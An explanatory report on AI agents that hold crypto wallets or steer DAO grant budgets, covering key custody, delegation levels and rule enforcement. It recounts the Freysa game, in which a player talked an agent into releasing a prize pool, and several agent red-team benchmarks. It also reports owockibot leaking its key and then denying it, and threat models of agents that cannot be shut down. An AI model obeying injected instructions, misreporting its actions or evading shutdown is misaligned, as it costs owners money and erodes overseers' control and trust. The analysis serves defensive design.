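# AI agents controlling treasuries and grant budgets: wallets, DAO funding and the rules that bound them

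## Wallets, smart contracts, DAOs and agents that spend

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending a payment, through software tools. Since late 2024, developers have given some agents cryptocurrency to spend, and over roughly the same period a few grant programmes have let models decide or influence who gets paid. In both cases, someone has to decide what the AI may do with the money and put that rule where it will be enforced.

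### Accounts, contracts and shared funds

Most of this happens on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers copy in full and that change only when enough of them agree on a new entry. A wallet is an account on such a ledger, and its private key is the secret number that authorises payments from it. The coins are entries in the ledger, and the owner holds only the key. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* explains that the chain changes only through transactions, and that an account has to sign each one. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, likens signing power to a bearer asset, because whoever has the key can spend. An ordinary web service, by contrast, can narrow or cancel the access codes it hands out.

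A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them only under the conditions in its code. In most cases nobody can change that code later, not even its author, as Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it, so every action it takes starts with a signed transaction.

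A DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs shared funds, called its treasury, through token votes and smart contracts. Votes are usually weighted by tokens held, so rich members have more say. The best-known early example, "The DAO", raised about 150 million dollars in 2016 before an attacker exploited a flaw in its contract. By the 2020s, hundreds of DAOs held billions of dollars between them, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. The introductory guide *What are DAOs?* describes the textbook model, in which a contract holds the treasury and only a vote can change the rules. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that practice is looser. A few trusted signers often control the treasury, much of the voting takes place off the chain, and many DAOs keep a security council that can overturn a vote.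 Some DAOs fund public goods, meaning things that many people use and no one can easily charge for, such as open-source software.

### The path of one payment

In a hypothetical case, a DAO that funds open-source software has an agent that pays small grants from a wallet of stablecoins, tokens that their issuer aims to keep worth a dollar each. A developer applies on the DAO's public forum for 800 dollars to maintain a mapping library. One of the DAO's three elected stewards tells the agent to deal with the application.

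Algithami divides the process of making a transfer into six stages: observing, reasoning, planning, authorising, executing and verifying. A designer can put a rule at any stage, though some rules are much stronger than others.

First the agent's software gathers the forum post, the wallet balance and anything else the designers thought relevant, and adds it to the text the model reads. A rule at this stage governs what gets in, such as whose posts the software fetches. Prompt injection also happens at this stage, when someone places text where the model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. The developer's application and the DAO's own instructions reach the model as the same kind of text, so unless the designers separate them well, the model can mistake a sentence in the application for an instruction.

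The model then produces text, which doesn't move money by itself. But part of that text can follow a fixed format that gives the name of a tool, a destination address and an amount, and the surrounding program treats this as a request to run the tool. Engineers call this tool calling. The rules that apply while the model is reasoning and planning are sentences in its instructions ("do not pay the same applicant twice in a month"), and they work only if the model follows them. Algithami points out that a language model's output can vary for the same input. A rule that the model followed in every test may therefore still fail in use.

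Ordinary code runs between the tool call and the signature, and a designer can add checks there that do not depend on the model's judgement. The code can compare the address with an allowlist (a list of the only addresses or actions that it permits), refuse payments above a certain sum, or wait until a person confirms. It can also simulate the payment by running it against a copy of the ledger to see which balances would change. If the developer's address is missing from the allowlist, the code drops the request.

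The payment then needs a signature. Whoever controls the key can refuse to sign, and the key doesn't have to be on the agent's machine. Some wallets require two or more parties to produce a valid signature, and one of them can be a separate service that refuses to sign any payment outside the policy.

The signed transaction then goes to the network, whose computers check that the signature matches the account and that the account has the funds. They do not check who wanted the payment or why. If a smart contract holds the money, its code can also reject a payment that exceeds a limit written into it, which leaves the ledger unchanged.

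Once the network has settled on the new entry, the 800-dollar payment can't be reversed. Marino and Juels contrast this with banks, which can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient. Stablecoins, which agents mostly use, are a partial exception. Allen and colleagues note that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. But this is far from a general refund service, and neither company seems likely to step in over a small grant. The last stage, in which the software reads the ledger to confirm what happened, can therefore only protect later payments. Allen and colleagues describe one such safeguard, a circuit breaker that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up.

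### Three degrees of delegation

Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, and Algithami sorts agents on blockchains into five patterns. Three levels are enough for tracking how money moves.

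At the lowest level, the model advises by scoring applications or drafting payments, and a person decides and signs. The model cannot lose funds directly, but it can mislead the signer. Algithami argues that this arrangement is only as strong as the clarity of the preview and the person's ability to evaluate it. Someone who approves forty technical summaries in an afternoon may not catch many problems.

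At the middle degree, the model decides and humans can veto. A payment might go out after two days unless a steward objects. Or the agent might make routine payments freely and ask for approval only when it meets a condition the DAO has marked as risky, which is close to the "approver" level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The framework's open problems include keeping such approvals meaningful once the user stops paying attention. A veto also works only if somebody notices the payment in time.

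At the highest degree of delegation, the model sends payments without anyone reviewing them first, though people can read the logs and may have an emergency switch. A smart contract can still limit whom the agent pays and how much. The degree of delegation doesn't determine how strict these limits are, so even a closely supervised agent may have no spending cap.

*AI & Autonomous Funding* (Owocki, 2026) describes a similar range for grant programmes, from software that supplies information to models that make binding decisions. A model can have great power over a budget without access to the wallet's private key. In Deep Funding, for example, competing models predict how expert jurors would value open-source projects, and those predictions determine the grants.

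Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy, the term promoters of agent wallets tend to use for the highest degree. The wallet lets the program pay without asking, but doesn't make it more intelligent, and the operator can still shut down the servers the program runs on. It is also hard to tell from outside which degree a system has reached, because the ledger shows the payment and the account but not who or what made the decision. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined four projects whose wallet addresses were public and could not establish for any of them whether software had started the transactions or a person had signed them by hand.

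### Three kinds of constraint

Three kinds of rules govern an agent's money. Authorisation rules determine who may order a payment. Spending limits restrict how much the agent may pay, to which addresses and how often. Purpose rules restrict what the money may be used for, such as a ban on funding projects that harm life. Purpose rules are ethical constraints, while the other two are meant to keep the money under control and limit losses.

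Suppose the invented DAO has one rule of each kind. Only its three stewards may tell the agent to pay. No grant may exceed 1,000 dollars, and recipients must be on a list of registered projects. The charter also forbids grants for work that harms living things. Suppose the developer instead wants the 800 dollars for a module that guides trawlers to spawning fish. A steward ordered the payment, the sum is under the cap, and the project is on the list. The order satisfies the authorisation rule and the spending limit but breaks the purpose rule.

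No step in the payment process is sure to catch this. Code can enforce an authorisation rule or a spending limit by comparing a signature, a number or an address with a stored value, but there is no stored value for "harms living things". A person or a model has to read the application, understand what the module is for and make a judgement that reasonable people might dispute. The DAO could do part of this work by vetting projects before it lists them, which turns the purpose rule into an allowlist that a contract can apply. That helps as long as the vetting was careful and the projects keep doing what they did when they joined, but the mapping library presumably looked harmless when it registered.

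Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. Anyone with the ledger and the rulebook can see that a payment was too large or went to an unlisted address. But a payment that breaks a rule about what the money is for looks like any other on the ledger, and any evidence of the breach is in the application or in what the recipient later builds.

A rule's strength depends partly on where it is written. The 1,000-dollar cap could be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a line in the payment tool or a condition in a smart contract, and it would be much weaker in the instructions than in the contract. In *AI Agents and Public Goods*, Owocki (2026) expects DAOs to move towards what he calls "constraint-first governance", which he advocates. Members would vote on mandates, permissions and values, and agents would make the individual decisions within them. If he is right, DAOs will have to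 rely on written constraints instead of case-by-case votes to control those decisions, and values are the hardest of these constraints to put into code.

### Why people hand over the money, and what is known so far

Speed is the most obvious reason. Marino and Juels observe that an agent can watch prices, wallets and social media all day and act on them faster than a person, and they quote a description of agents' inability to transact as a "huge limiting factor". Allen and colleagues add that very small payments never caught on among people browsing the web, because deciding whether a page is worth a few cents takes more effort than the amount justifies. A program can simply apply a policy that its owner set once. It does not strictly need a blockchain to do this, since it can also use conventional payment systems, and Allen and colleagues ask the crypto industry for figures showing that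 its own systems work better.

For grants, the argument is more about scale. Owocki describes funding public goods as an information problem because the software behind Ethereum alone has over 40,000 links between projects and the code they rely on, too many for any panel of people to weigh. Another reason is dislike of committees. DAO votes suffer from apathy, vote-buying and the influence of large holders, and wariness of trusted intermediaries is a large part of crypto culture. The same dislike also leads to alternatives without AI, such as the treasuries Owocki describes called Revnets, which follow fixed rules from launch and have no owner, votes or AI model.

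There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Yu and colleagues started with more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, narrowed them to those concerned with investment, and studied ten closely. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled funds. Yu and colleagues could find the amount under management at the end of November 2025 for five of the ten, and four of those managed less than 140,000 dollars each. The fifth, Giza, managed about 6.9 million dollars across 30,000 agents, or about 230 dollars per agent. A partly overlapping set of eleven agent treasuries had over 30 million dollars in paper gains, while people who had bought the agents' tokens had lost 191.7 million dollars in total. Yu and colleagues do not claim that their ten projects are representative, and two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm.

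Counts of registered agents are even less informative. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents listed under ERC-8004, a standard for publishing an agent's identity and reputation on a blockchain, and classed 0.9% as genuine. Nearly all the rest were empty placeholders or template copies that hardly anyone returned to after registering them.

The remaining evidence is mostly small experiments and publicised failures. Algithami warns that researchers publish successful deployments more readily than unsuccessful ones. Press coverage probably favours failures, since a grant of 800 dollars that arrived safely would not have made the news. Marino and Juels list three newsworthy mishaps: one agent sent far too much money, another obeyed an attacker, and a third set out to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Neither kind of source can be used to estimate how often agents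 with wallets go wrong.

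## Who holds the keys and who can switch the agent off

When an agent's wallet pays the wrong person, the possible responses depend largely on where the private key is kept. Delaroche (2025), an architect at Google Cloud, thinks the practical prospects of agents on blockchains depend on who hosts the agent and who holds the key. These can be different parties. If a developer runs the agent on a rented server and a wallet company keeps the key, the developer can stop the agent from requesting payments, and the company can refuse to make them.

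Most systems handle the agent's wallet key in one of four ways, or a mix of them. The agent's creator or a company can hold the key and pay on the agent's behalf. Developers can also leave the key in a file or setting that the agent can read, or put it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside or alter it.

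| Where the key is | Who can pay | Who can stop a payment | Who can read the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the creator | The creator, whatever the agent asks for | The creator, by not signing | The creator, and anyone who breaks into the creator's devices |
| With a company | The company, usually on orders from the agent or its owner | The company, and the owner if the company lets owners suspend an agent | The company, depending on how it stores keys |
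| Where the agent can read it | The agent, and anyone with a copy of the key | Whoever runs the agent's server, but only for payments the agent makes | The agent, whoever runs its server, and anyone who sees the key in the agent's output |
| In sealed hardware | The program inside the hardware | Whoever runs the machine, by switching it off | No person, if the hardware generated the key itself |

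### A person with the key

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024 and let it post on X. It promoted Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a joke token that other people had launched based on its writings, and the press began calling the chatbot a crypto millionaire. Marino and Juels cite it as the most famous example of an agent that transacts in crypto autonomously.

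Ayrey said that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet himself, in a post on X reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and promised to leave the bot's tokens alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. IQ.wiki dates the post to 21 October 2024. Six days earlier, the blockchain analytics firm Arkham (2024) had noted that the bot relied on human intermediaries to set up its wallet.

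In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot 50,000 dollars in bitcoin, with no conditions. This money had tighter controls. According to a press profile, *Truth Terminal*, it went into a separate wallet, and withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council, so the bot couldn't spend it on its own.

The bot did have influence over Ayrey. He asks it what it wants and works to carry out its wishes, according to the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said it had persuaded him to act on its behalf, but that he was unclear where "the agent" was in all this. He also described choosing which branches of the model's output to continue. He had said on X that the bot wrote all its tweets itself. Both accounts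 can be true if he was choosing among texts the model had written, but then he was shaping the posts as well as controlling the payments.

Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another joke token. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that he sold them privately, on condition that they be "held responsibly". CryptoRank valued the bot's portfolio at $43 million, in more than 500 donated tokens, most of which nobody could sell quickly without wrecking the projects behind them. CryptoRank also said that humans control the wallets of all AI agents, which was too broad a claim but true of this bot.

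The ethical constraints in this case applied to Ayrey and the buyers rather than to the bot. Ayrey said it would be unfair for him to trade GOAT because he knew so much about the bot's inner workings, and he wanted the Fartcoin buyers to behave responsibly. Both constraints seem to have depended on people keeping their word. In October 2025, a year after he promised to move the wallet to a legal entity, Ayrey was still building a non-profit foundation around the bot. He says the foundation is meant to secure the bot's autonomy safely until governments give AIs legal rights.

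It is harder to establish who controlled ai16z, which began as a parody of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Owocki recounts its history without saying who held the keys to its treasury. Cryptopolitan's article *Can AI agents protect private keys?* says that in the early projects, teams made the trades and controlled the wallets on the agents' behalf. That probably describes ai16z too, but the remark is general, so it is weak evidence about this fund. The project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025 and is now an open-source framework for building agents, and each developer who uses it has to decide where to keep the agent's key.

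Leaving the key with people is also risky. Step Finance, a platform for managing investments on the Solana blockchain, lost 27.3 million dollars in early 2026, and some accounts have counted this as an AI-agent failure. Its team blamed executives' compromised devices. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reports the same cause and points out that auditing a treasury's contracts does not protect it if infected laptops can sign its transactions. On that account, the loss was a failure of human custody and is not evidence about whether agents can be trusted with money.

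### A company with the key

Delaroche expects that most cryptocurrency users won't run their own secure servers. One likely result is a custodial service, in which users hand their funds to a company's agent. The company can sign for any amount in the wallet, so users have to trust it to follow the agreed policy and return their money on request. Marino and Juels observe that custody also gives governments a point of control, because they can regulate a company that holds keys much as they regulate a bank.

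In a narrower version, the company stores the key and signs with it but doesn't run the agent. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, includes a suggestion to use Amazon's existing cloud services for this. The agent sends a transaction to the signing service, which checks the owner's permissions and returns a signature if the request passes. These permissions can include limits on where in the world the agent may operate. The agent never has access to the key, so it can't reveal it.

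The contributor adds that someone who broke into the service would find only encrypted keys. But an intruder on the agent's own server doesn't need the key, because they can request signatures as the agent would, and the service will sign whatever the permissions allow. The owner can respond by withdrawing the permissions.

In March 2025, aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets on X, lost about 55 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), then worth roughly 100,000 dollars. The attacker got in through the dashboard that its operators used to run it. Marino and Juels call the cause "command injection", which could wrongly suggest that someone talked the model into paying. An attacker with access to that dashboard can give orders as the operators do, so even a model that was perfect at spotting manipulation might have paid.

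Storing the key more securely would not have prevented the losses at aixbt unless the key holder also checked the payment orders. A spending cap in a smart contract would have limited those losses even though the attacker had access to the dashboard. The wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a related weakness, since public messages could serve as payment orders.

### An agent that can read its own key

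The makers of Gitcoin, a platform for funding public goods, launched owockibot as an experiment in letting an agent manage money. Its main job was to build apps and collect feedback on them, and it had a treasury to pay for the work. It also ran a board where people posted small paid tasks for other agents. Kryll's *Owockibot Audit Report*, an unsigned page on a token-rating site, counts more than 100 of these tasks, averaging about $56 each.

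In early February 2026 the bot published the private key to its hot wallet, a wallet whose key is kept on a machine connected to the internet. The key appeared in several public places, including a GitHub repository, but the bot denied publishing it. About $2,100 went missing. Cryptopolitan reports that the developers had deployed the bot quickly, without thorough security, and that some of the information it could access was in plain text. The experiment ended five days after the leak. The team disconnected the bot and said it would not get internet access again.

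The underlying weakness is that a key in the text a model reads can turn up in the text it writes, such as a reply, a log or a code file. Telling the model to keep the key secret only makes this less likely. Crypto developers had fair warning, because they had already run games in which people paid to try to persuade an agent to give up its money or its key (Freysa is the best known).

The bot's denial that it published the key is harder to interpret, because an agent may give a plausible answer without checking where it has posted. The denial was therefore of little use to the people trying to work out what had happened. Cryptopolitan reports that investigators used other AI agents to try to reconstruct how the key got into the repository, but the exact sequence was still unknown when the article came out.

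Disconnecting the bot could not undo the leak either, because anyone who had copied the key could still sign payments from that wallet. The only real remedy is to move the money to a wallet with a different key before someone else takes it. The team had given the bot little to spend, and this crude constraint was the one that worked. It limited the loss to about what the bot's board paid for 37 average tasks.

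It is less clear what happened to owockibot afterwards. Kryll says that Kevin Owocki halted its crypto operations to rebuild it with security first. But on 2 March, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Owockibot creates always-on marketplace with Gitcoin-style coordination tools* (2026) described a marketplace for paid tasks as though it were already operating. The item reads like promotional copy, so it's weak evidence that the bot had its wallet back. Owocki's article on agents and public goods, published three days later, doesn't mention the bot.

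Other agents have had the same weakness without publishing anything. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their files and accounts. Rekt News reports that researchers found OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet and keys stored in plain text. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that an outsider who reaches the control panel can read any keys stored in the agent's settings.

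### A key that no person can read

Sealed hardware is meant to solve this problem, and crypto companies already use it widely. Allen and colleagues say that builders use trusted computing to assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

In rough outline, the hardware loads the agent's program and keeps the key in memory that the rest of the machine can't read. It issues an attestation, a signed certificate stating which program is running. Outsiders can compare the attestation with the published code to check that the operator hasn't swapped in a different program. When the agent decides to pay, it signs the transaction inside the hardware, so the key never leaves.

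Whether this keeps the key from everyone depends on where the key came from. In the version on the Ethereum forum, the user creates the key and places it in the hardware, so the user may still have a copy. Only a key that the hardware generates itself starts out unknown to any person. The hardware can also have flaws that let a skilled attacker extract the key. Another contributor to the thread points out that an attacker who can change what the program does can also extract its secrets, while one who has only stolen a secret can't necessarily change the program. On this view, relying on the hardware to show which program ran would be safer than trusting it with a secret.

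An attestation doesn't establish that the program makes good decisions. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers could induce ElizaOS agents to make unauthorised transactions by slightly altering their stored memory. Sealed hardware would stop the machine's operator from tampering with that memory, but it wouldn't help if the misleading text came from a social media site the agent was supposed to read.

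The operator can also interrupt the hardware and restart it from an earlier checkpoint, which erases whatever the agent has learned since. An agent that kept its list of completed grants only in memory could then pay one of them twice unless it checked the ledger first. Researchers have proposed having several sealed machines track the latest state together, or recording it on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues cite work showing that developers often get the blockchain version wrong.

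The forum thread sketches some ways to avoid depending on one sealed machine. In one, the user splits the key into shares and gives each to a different computer running its own copy of the agent. The computers agree on a payment and then sign it together without ever assembling the whole key, so the money is safe as long as most of the computers are. But the user has to pay for several copies of the agent, and the copies may not agree on what to pay because a model's output can vary.

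Another approach leaves the key on the user's phone. The server sends each proposed payment with a mathematical proof that the agreed program produced it, and the phone signs only if the proof is valid. A reply in the thread suggests removing the private key and having a smart contract check the proof and release the money. Producing such proofs for an advanced model is still extremely demanding, and a valid proof would show only that the right program had run, so someone could still have tricked the program into proposing the payment.

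People can still approve an agent's transactions without needing to see its key. *Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP* (2026) describes a design for bitcoin wallets in which the agent can look up balances and network fees freely but cannot sign or send anything by itself. The agent prepares a batch of transactions, a person approves the batch by signing it from a separate wallet, and the sealed hardware checks that signature before proceeding.

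Without a rule like that, the only way left to stop a sealed agent is to switch off the machine, which stops payments but doesn't release the money. If the hardware held the only copy of the key and the designers provided no means of recovery, the funds would stay on the ledger and nobody could spend them. A creator who holds the key can shut down an agent and keep its treasury, but the operator of a sealed agent may have to give up the treasury to stop the agent.

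### Automation, and agents that nobody can stop

Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A program has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if outsiders can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which is what people usually mean when they call a smart contract autonomous. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy. A wallet adds to neither, so Allen and colleagues call what it brings automation. They think promoters of agent wallets confuse the two kinds of autonomy when they claim, as they often do, that an agent with money can earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

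They do grant blockchains one advantage over conventional payment systems. A public blockchain can treat a payment from a program exactly like a payment from a person, and no central company can easily block it. Marino and Juels find the same property alarming. In their main hypothetical case, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The agent's address doesn't reveal who operates it, so the authorities may not know whose server to shut down. Even if they find the server and shut it down, nobody can delete the contract, which can go on attracting victims.

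Marino and Juels take the scenario further by supposing that the agent itself runs on a decentralised network. This is already possible to some extent, because a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain project Oasis lets developers run agents on a network of sealed machines. Switching off one machine might then not stop the agent. They conclude that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, and that developers should test for it before releasing a model. They note that some tests of a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running already include setting up a bitcoin wallet.

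The two positions are closer than they look. Ari Juels co-authored the paper and co-edited the survey, and the survey's summary warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" where developers combine AI with decentralisation and cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues describe what a wallet adds by itself, while Marino and Juels worry about a wallet combined with permanent contracts, anonymous addresses and perhaps hosting that no single party controls. The danger depends on whether someone who wants to stop the agent can find the computers it relies on and has the power to turn them off.

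So far the known cases fit the survey's description better. Truth Terminal hardly counts as automated payment, since Ayrey controlled the wallet, and ai16z was probably similar in its early days. Owockibot was automated, but its team was able to disconnect it within days. The aixbt loss came from too much outside control over the agent. Marino and Juels report no case of an agent that its operators tried and failed to shut down.

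Their argument applies better to what happens to the money and the tokens. Switching off owockibot could not bring back the $2,100. If Ayrey deleted Truth Terminal tomorrow, people could still trade GOAT, because the token doesn't depend on the bot. These harms are mild, if they are harms at all, but they show why shutting down the software may not be enough.

It also matters who can switch the agent off. An operator's ability to shut down an agent is reassuring if the operator is Ayrey or the owockibot team. It doesn't help the victims of an operator who built the agent to defraud them, or who has lost interest and left it running on a prepaid server. In those cases somebody else has to intervene, and they first have to find out where the agent is running. Allen and colleagues note that agents also rely on models that other people can shut down, which may offer a way to intervene. If an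 agent on decentralised hardware uses a model that a company hosts, the company can cut it off, provided it can tell which customer is the agent. An agent that runs an openly available model on its own machines can't be stopped this way.

Marino and Juels concede that exchanges can identify people when they turn crypto into ordinary money, that some contracts have escape hatches that let someone intervene, and that Ethereum's community has reversed transactions at least once. A critic could also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by software instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a scale that people can't, and that agents can cause harm through error or misaligned goals without anyone intending it. That seems right, but it is an argument about what could happen. The losses at owockibot and aixbt had more familiar causes, an exposed key and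 a breached control panel.

Proposed safeguards include wallets that need a human signature as well as the agent's, and kill switches in the contracts that agents publish. Either one puts a person back in control, so the owner has to protect that person's devices from the kind of attack that emptied Step Finance's treasury, and users have to trust that person not to freeze the money for bad reasons. Developers who choose sealed hardware to avoid trusting anyone with the key may object to a kill switch for the same reason.

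## Prohibitions written into an agent's instructions

The easiest way to restrict an agent that signs its own payments is to tell it what not to do. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's message, and doesn't have to write code or find someone to approve each payment. In November 2024, a public game called Freysa tested such a rule with real money.

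Freysa, an AI agent, controlled a pool of ether. Its developers instructed it never to release the money, published the instruction, and invited people to pay to try to persuade it otherwise. The instruction ended with the claim that the rule "cannot change under any circumstances". According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and the price rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The developers added 70% of every fee to the pool, which started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's public code.

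The first 481 messages failed. Some players posed as security auditors, and others tried philosophical or emotional appeals. The 482nd message, from a player called p0pular.eth, led the model to misread the purpose of its payment action and release the whole pool. The Block reports 195 players and a prize of $47,316.05. The Decoder also reports 482 attempts and a prize of $47,000. Alea Research reports a prize of 13.19 ETH, which matches The Block's figure if one ether was worth about $3,590.

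### A rule as text and a rule as code

The winner didn't have to change the rule or argue that it was wrong. A model can treat "never send the money" as binding and still send the money if it misinterprets which actions count as sending it. The model has to interpret both the written prohibition and the action it is about to take, and an attacker can mislead it about either.

A check in code, such as an allowlist, involves no such interpretation. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out conditions for such a check, none of which a sentence in a prompt meets. The same request must always get the same decision, no model may take part in making it, and no payment may run without approval. If the checking service is down, the software must refuse the payment.

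In this report's terms, Freysa's rule was a spending limit of zero, which would have been easy to enforce in code. If the developers had left out the payment tool, no message could have released the ether, but the game needed a payment to be possible. The game did use a smart contract. Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*, a vendor's blog post, says it verified the agent's signed instruction before paying the winner. On that account, the code checked that the order came from the agent but did not enforce the ban on paying, which was only text in the agent's instructions.

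Code checks also have gaps. Uchibeke's design assumes that the surrounding software runs the check before every payment, so an attacker who controls that software can skip it. The check also judges each request separately, so several small payments could each pass and together exceed what the owner meant to allow, unless the code keeps a running total.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each message independently has the same probability p of breaking the rule. The chance that n messages all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, the rule holds against an average of 199 out of 200 messages, which would look excellent in ordinary testing, but the chance that at least one of 482 messages breaks it is about 91%.

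| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 482 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 91% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 38% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 6,932 |

If a model is ten times harder to fool, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts, which helps only if attempts are scarce or expensive. Keeping the risk of losing the pool under 1% over 482 attempts would require a model that fails no more than about once in 48,000 attempts.

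The 0.5% is an illustration, since nobody measured Freysa's failure rate. A single win at the 482nd attempt suggests about 0.2%, but one win is too little data for a precise estimate. Even if the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130.

Freysa's fees made attempts expensive but also increased the prize. The first message cost about 0.3% of the pool. The last cost 449.22 dollars, a little under 1% of the pool, so it was a good bet for anyone who thought their message had better than a 1% chance. Attackers elsewhere may pay nothing, for instance if they hide instructions in a grant application. A developer can limit how many messages one account sends, though this does little against someone who can open more accounts.

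### How far the Freysa result generalises

The contest attracted people who wanted to break the rule and paid them for doing it. Starlog quotes the game's documentation as saying that safety developers "are routinely able to break AI system prompts", so the organisers presumably expected someone to win. Even without a winner, most of the money would probably have gone to players, because the games' fallback terms generally gave the last person to send a message a larger share and split the rest among the others. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often an agent would pay out in ordinary use, when most users aren't trying to trick it.

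The attempts weren't independent either. The 195 players averaged about two and a half messages each, and a player whose first idea failed could try a better one. According to SourcePulse, the agent also learned from earlier conversations, which might have made later attacks harder. The formula shows why a small failure rate becomes dangerous over many attempts, but we can't use it to reconstruct what happened in this game.

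The model was also one available in 2024, and the developers didn't name it. The contest didn't test moral judgement, because the rule forbade every payment and Freysa never had to decide whether a recipient deserved the money or whether a project would do harm.

### The later rounds

The second round, Act II, was similar to the first, but the developers lowered the maximum fee to 20 dollars because the cost had put people off. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that a player won 12,920.08 dollars in a similar way to the first winner. In answers the developers passed on to The Block, Freysa claimed that its systems were becoming more resistant to manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with two losses to similar tricks.

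Act III dropped the prohibition. Players had to get the agent to say "I love you" in a five-message conversation, while the developers gradually revealed its system prompt over seven days. The winner received $20,843.04, which brought the total for the three rounds to about $81,000. Two more games offered prizes for the best written submissions.

Act IV began on 22 February 2025. Each player had an AI "twin", and the twins competed for influence on a private social network over 18 days. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reports more than 1,200 twins and a prize pool above 200,000 dollars. This was the largest pool of the series, but only Acts I and II tested whether an agent would obey a rule against paying.

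### Whether newer models keep such rules

Models can break written rules even when nobody is attacking them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that models of the time often failed to follow their system prompts even with no conflicting messages.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest than Freysa, inviting people to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that over 62,000 succeeded. The success rate was 5.7% when attackers typed directly to the agent, as Freysa's players did, and 27.1% when they planted instructions in material the agent read.

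The researchers then selected strong attacks from the contest and ran them again on 19 models. One attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts broke nearly all of them. This roughly matches the formula, which gives an 89% chance of success after ten attempts at 20% each. But these attacks had already worked, so the figures describe a well-prepared attacker. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting them.

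Newer models do better, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on scenarios in which a lower-priority message conflicted with a higher-priority one. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt's rules, the models followed the rules 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which tools they could use, and Freysa's ban on paying was a rule of this kind. Overall scores, which also cover instructions hidden in tool results, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

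McCauley and colleagues also tried stricter wording, including instructions to ignore any attempt to override the rule. This helped only some models, so the wording in Freysa's instructions that its rule could never change may have added little protection. The benchmark builds its tests from templates, so it may miss weaknesses that a person could find by reading the model's replies and trying again.

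The closest successor to Freysa is a contest that Uchibeke's company, APort, launched in March 2026, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making payments. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy that let the agent pay anyone, and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive policy that gave it no power to pay. The zero was guaranteed as long as the code worked, which weakens the comparison. Uchibeke concedes this in a later paper.

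Uchibeke (2026) made a fairer comparison in *APort Vault* by replaying 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. At three of the five difficulty levels, the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients. When only the model enforced this restriction, 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%) ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient. With a code check in front of the payment tool, none of 69,297 runs did, and the agent still made permitted payments in 25,370 of them.

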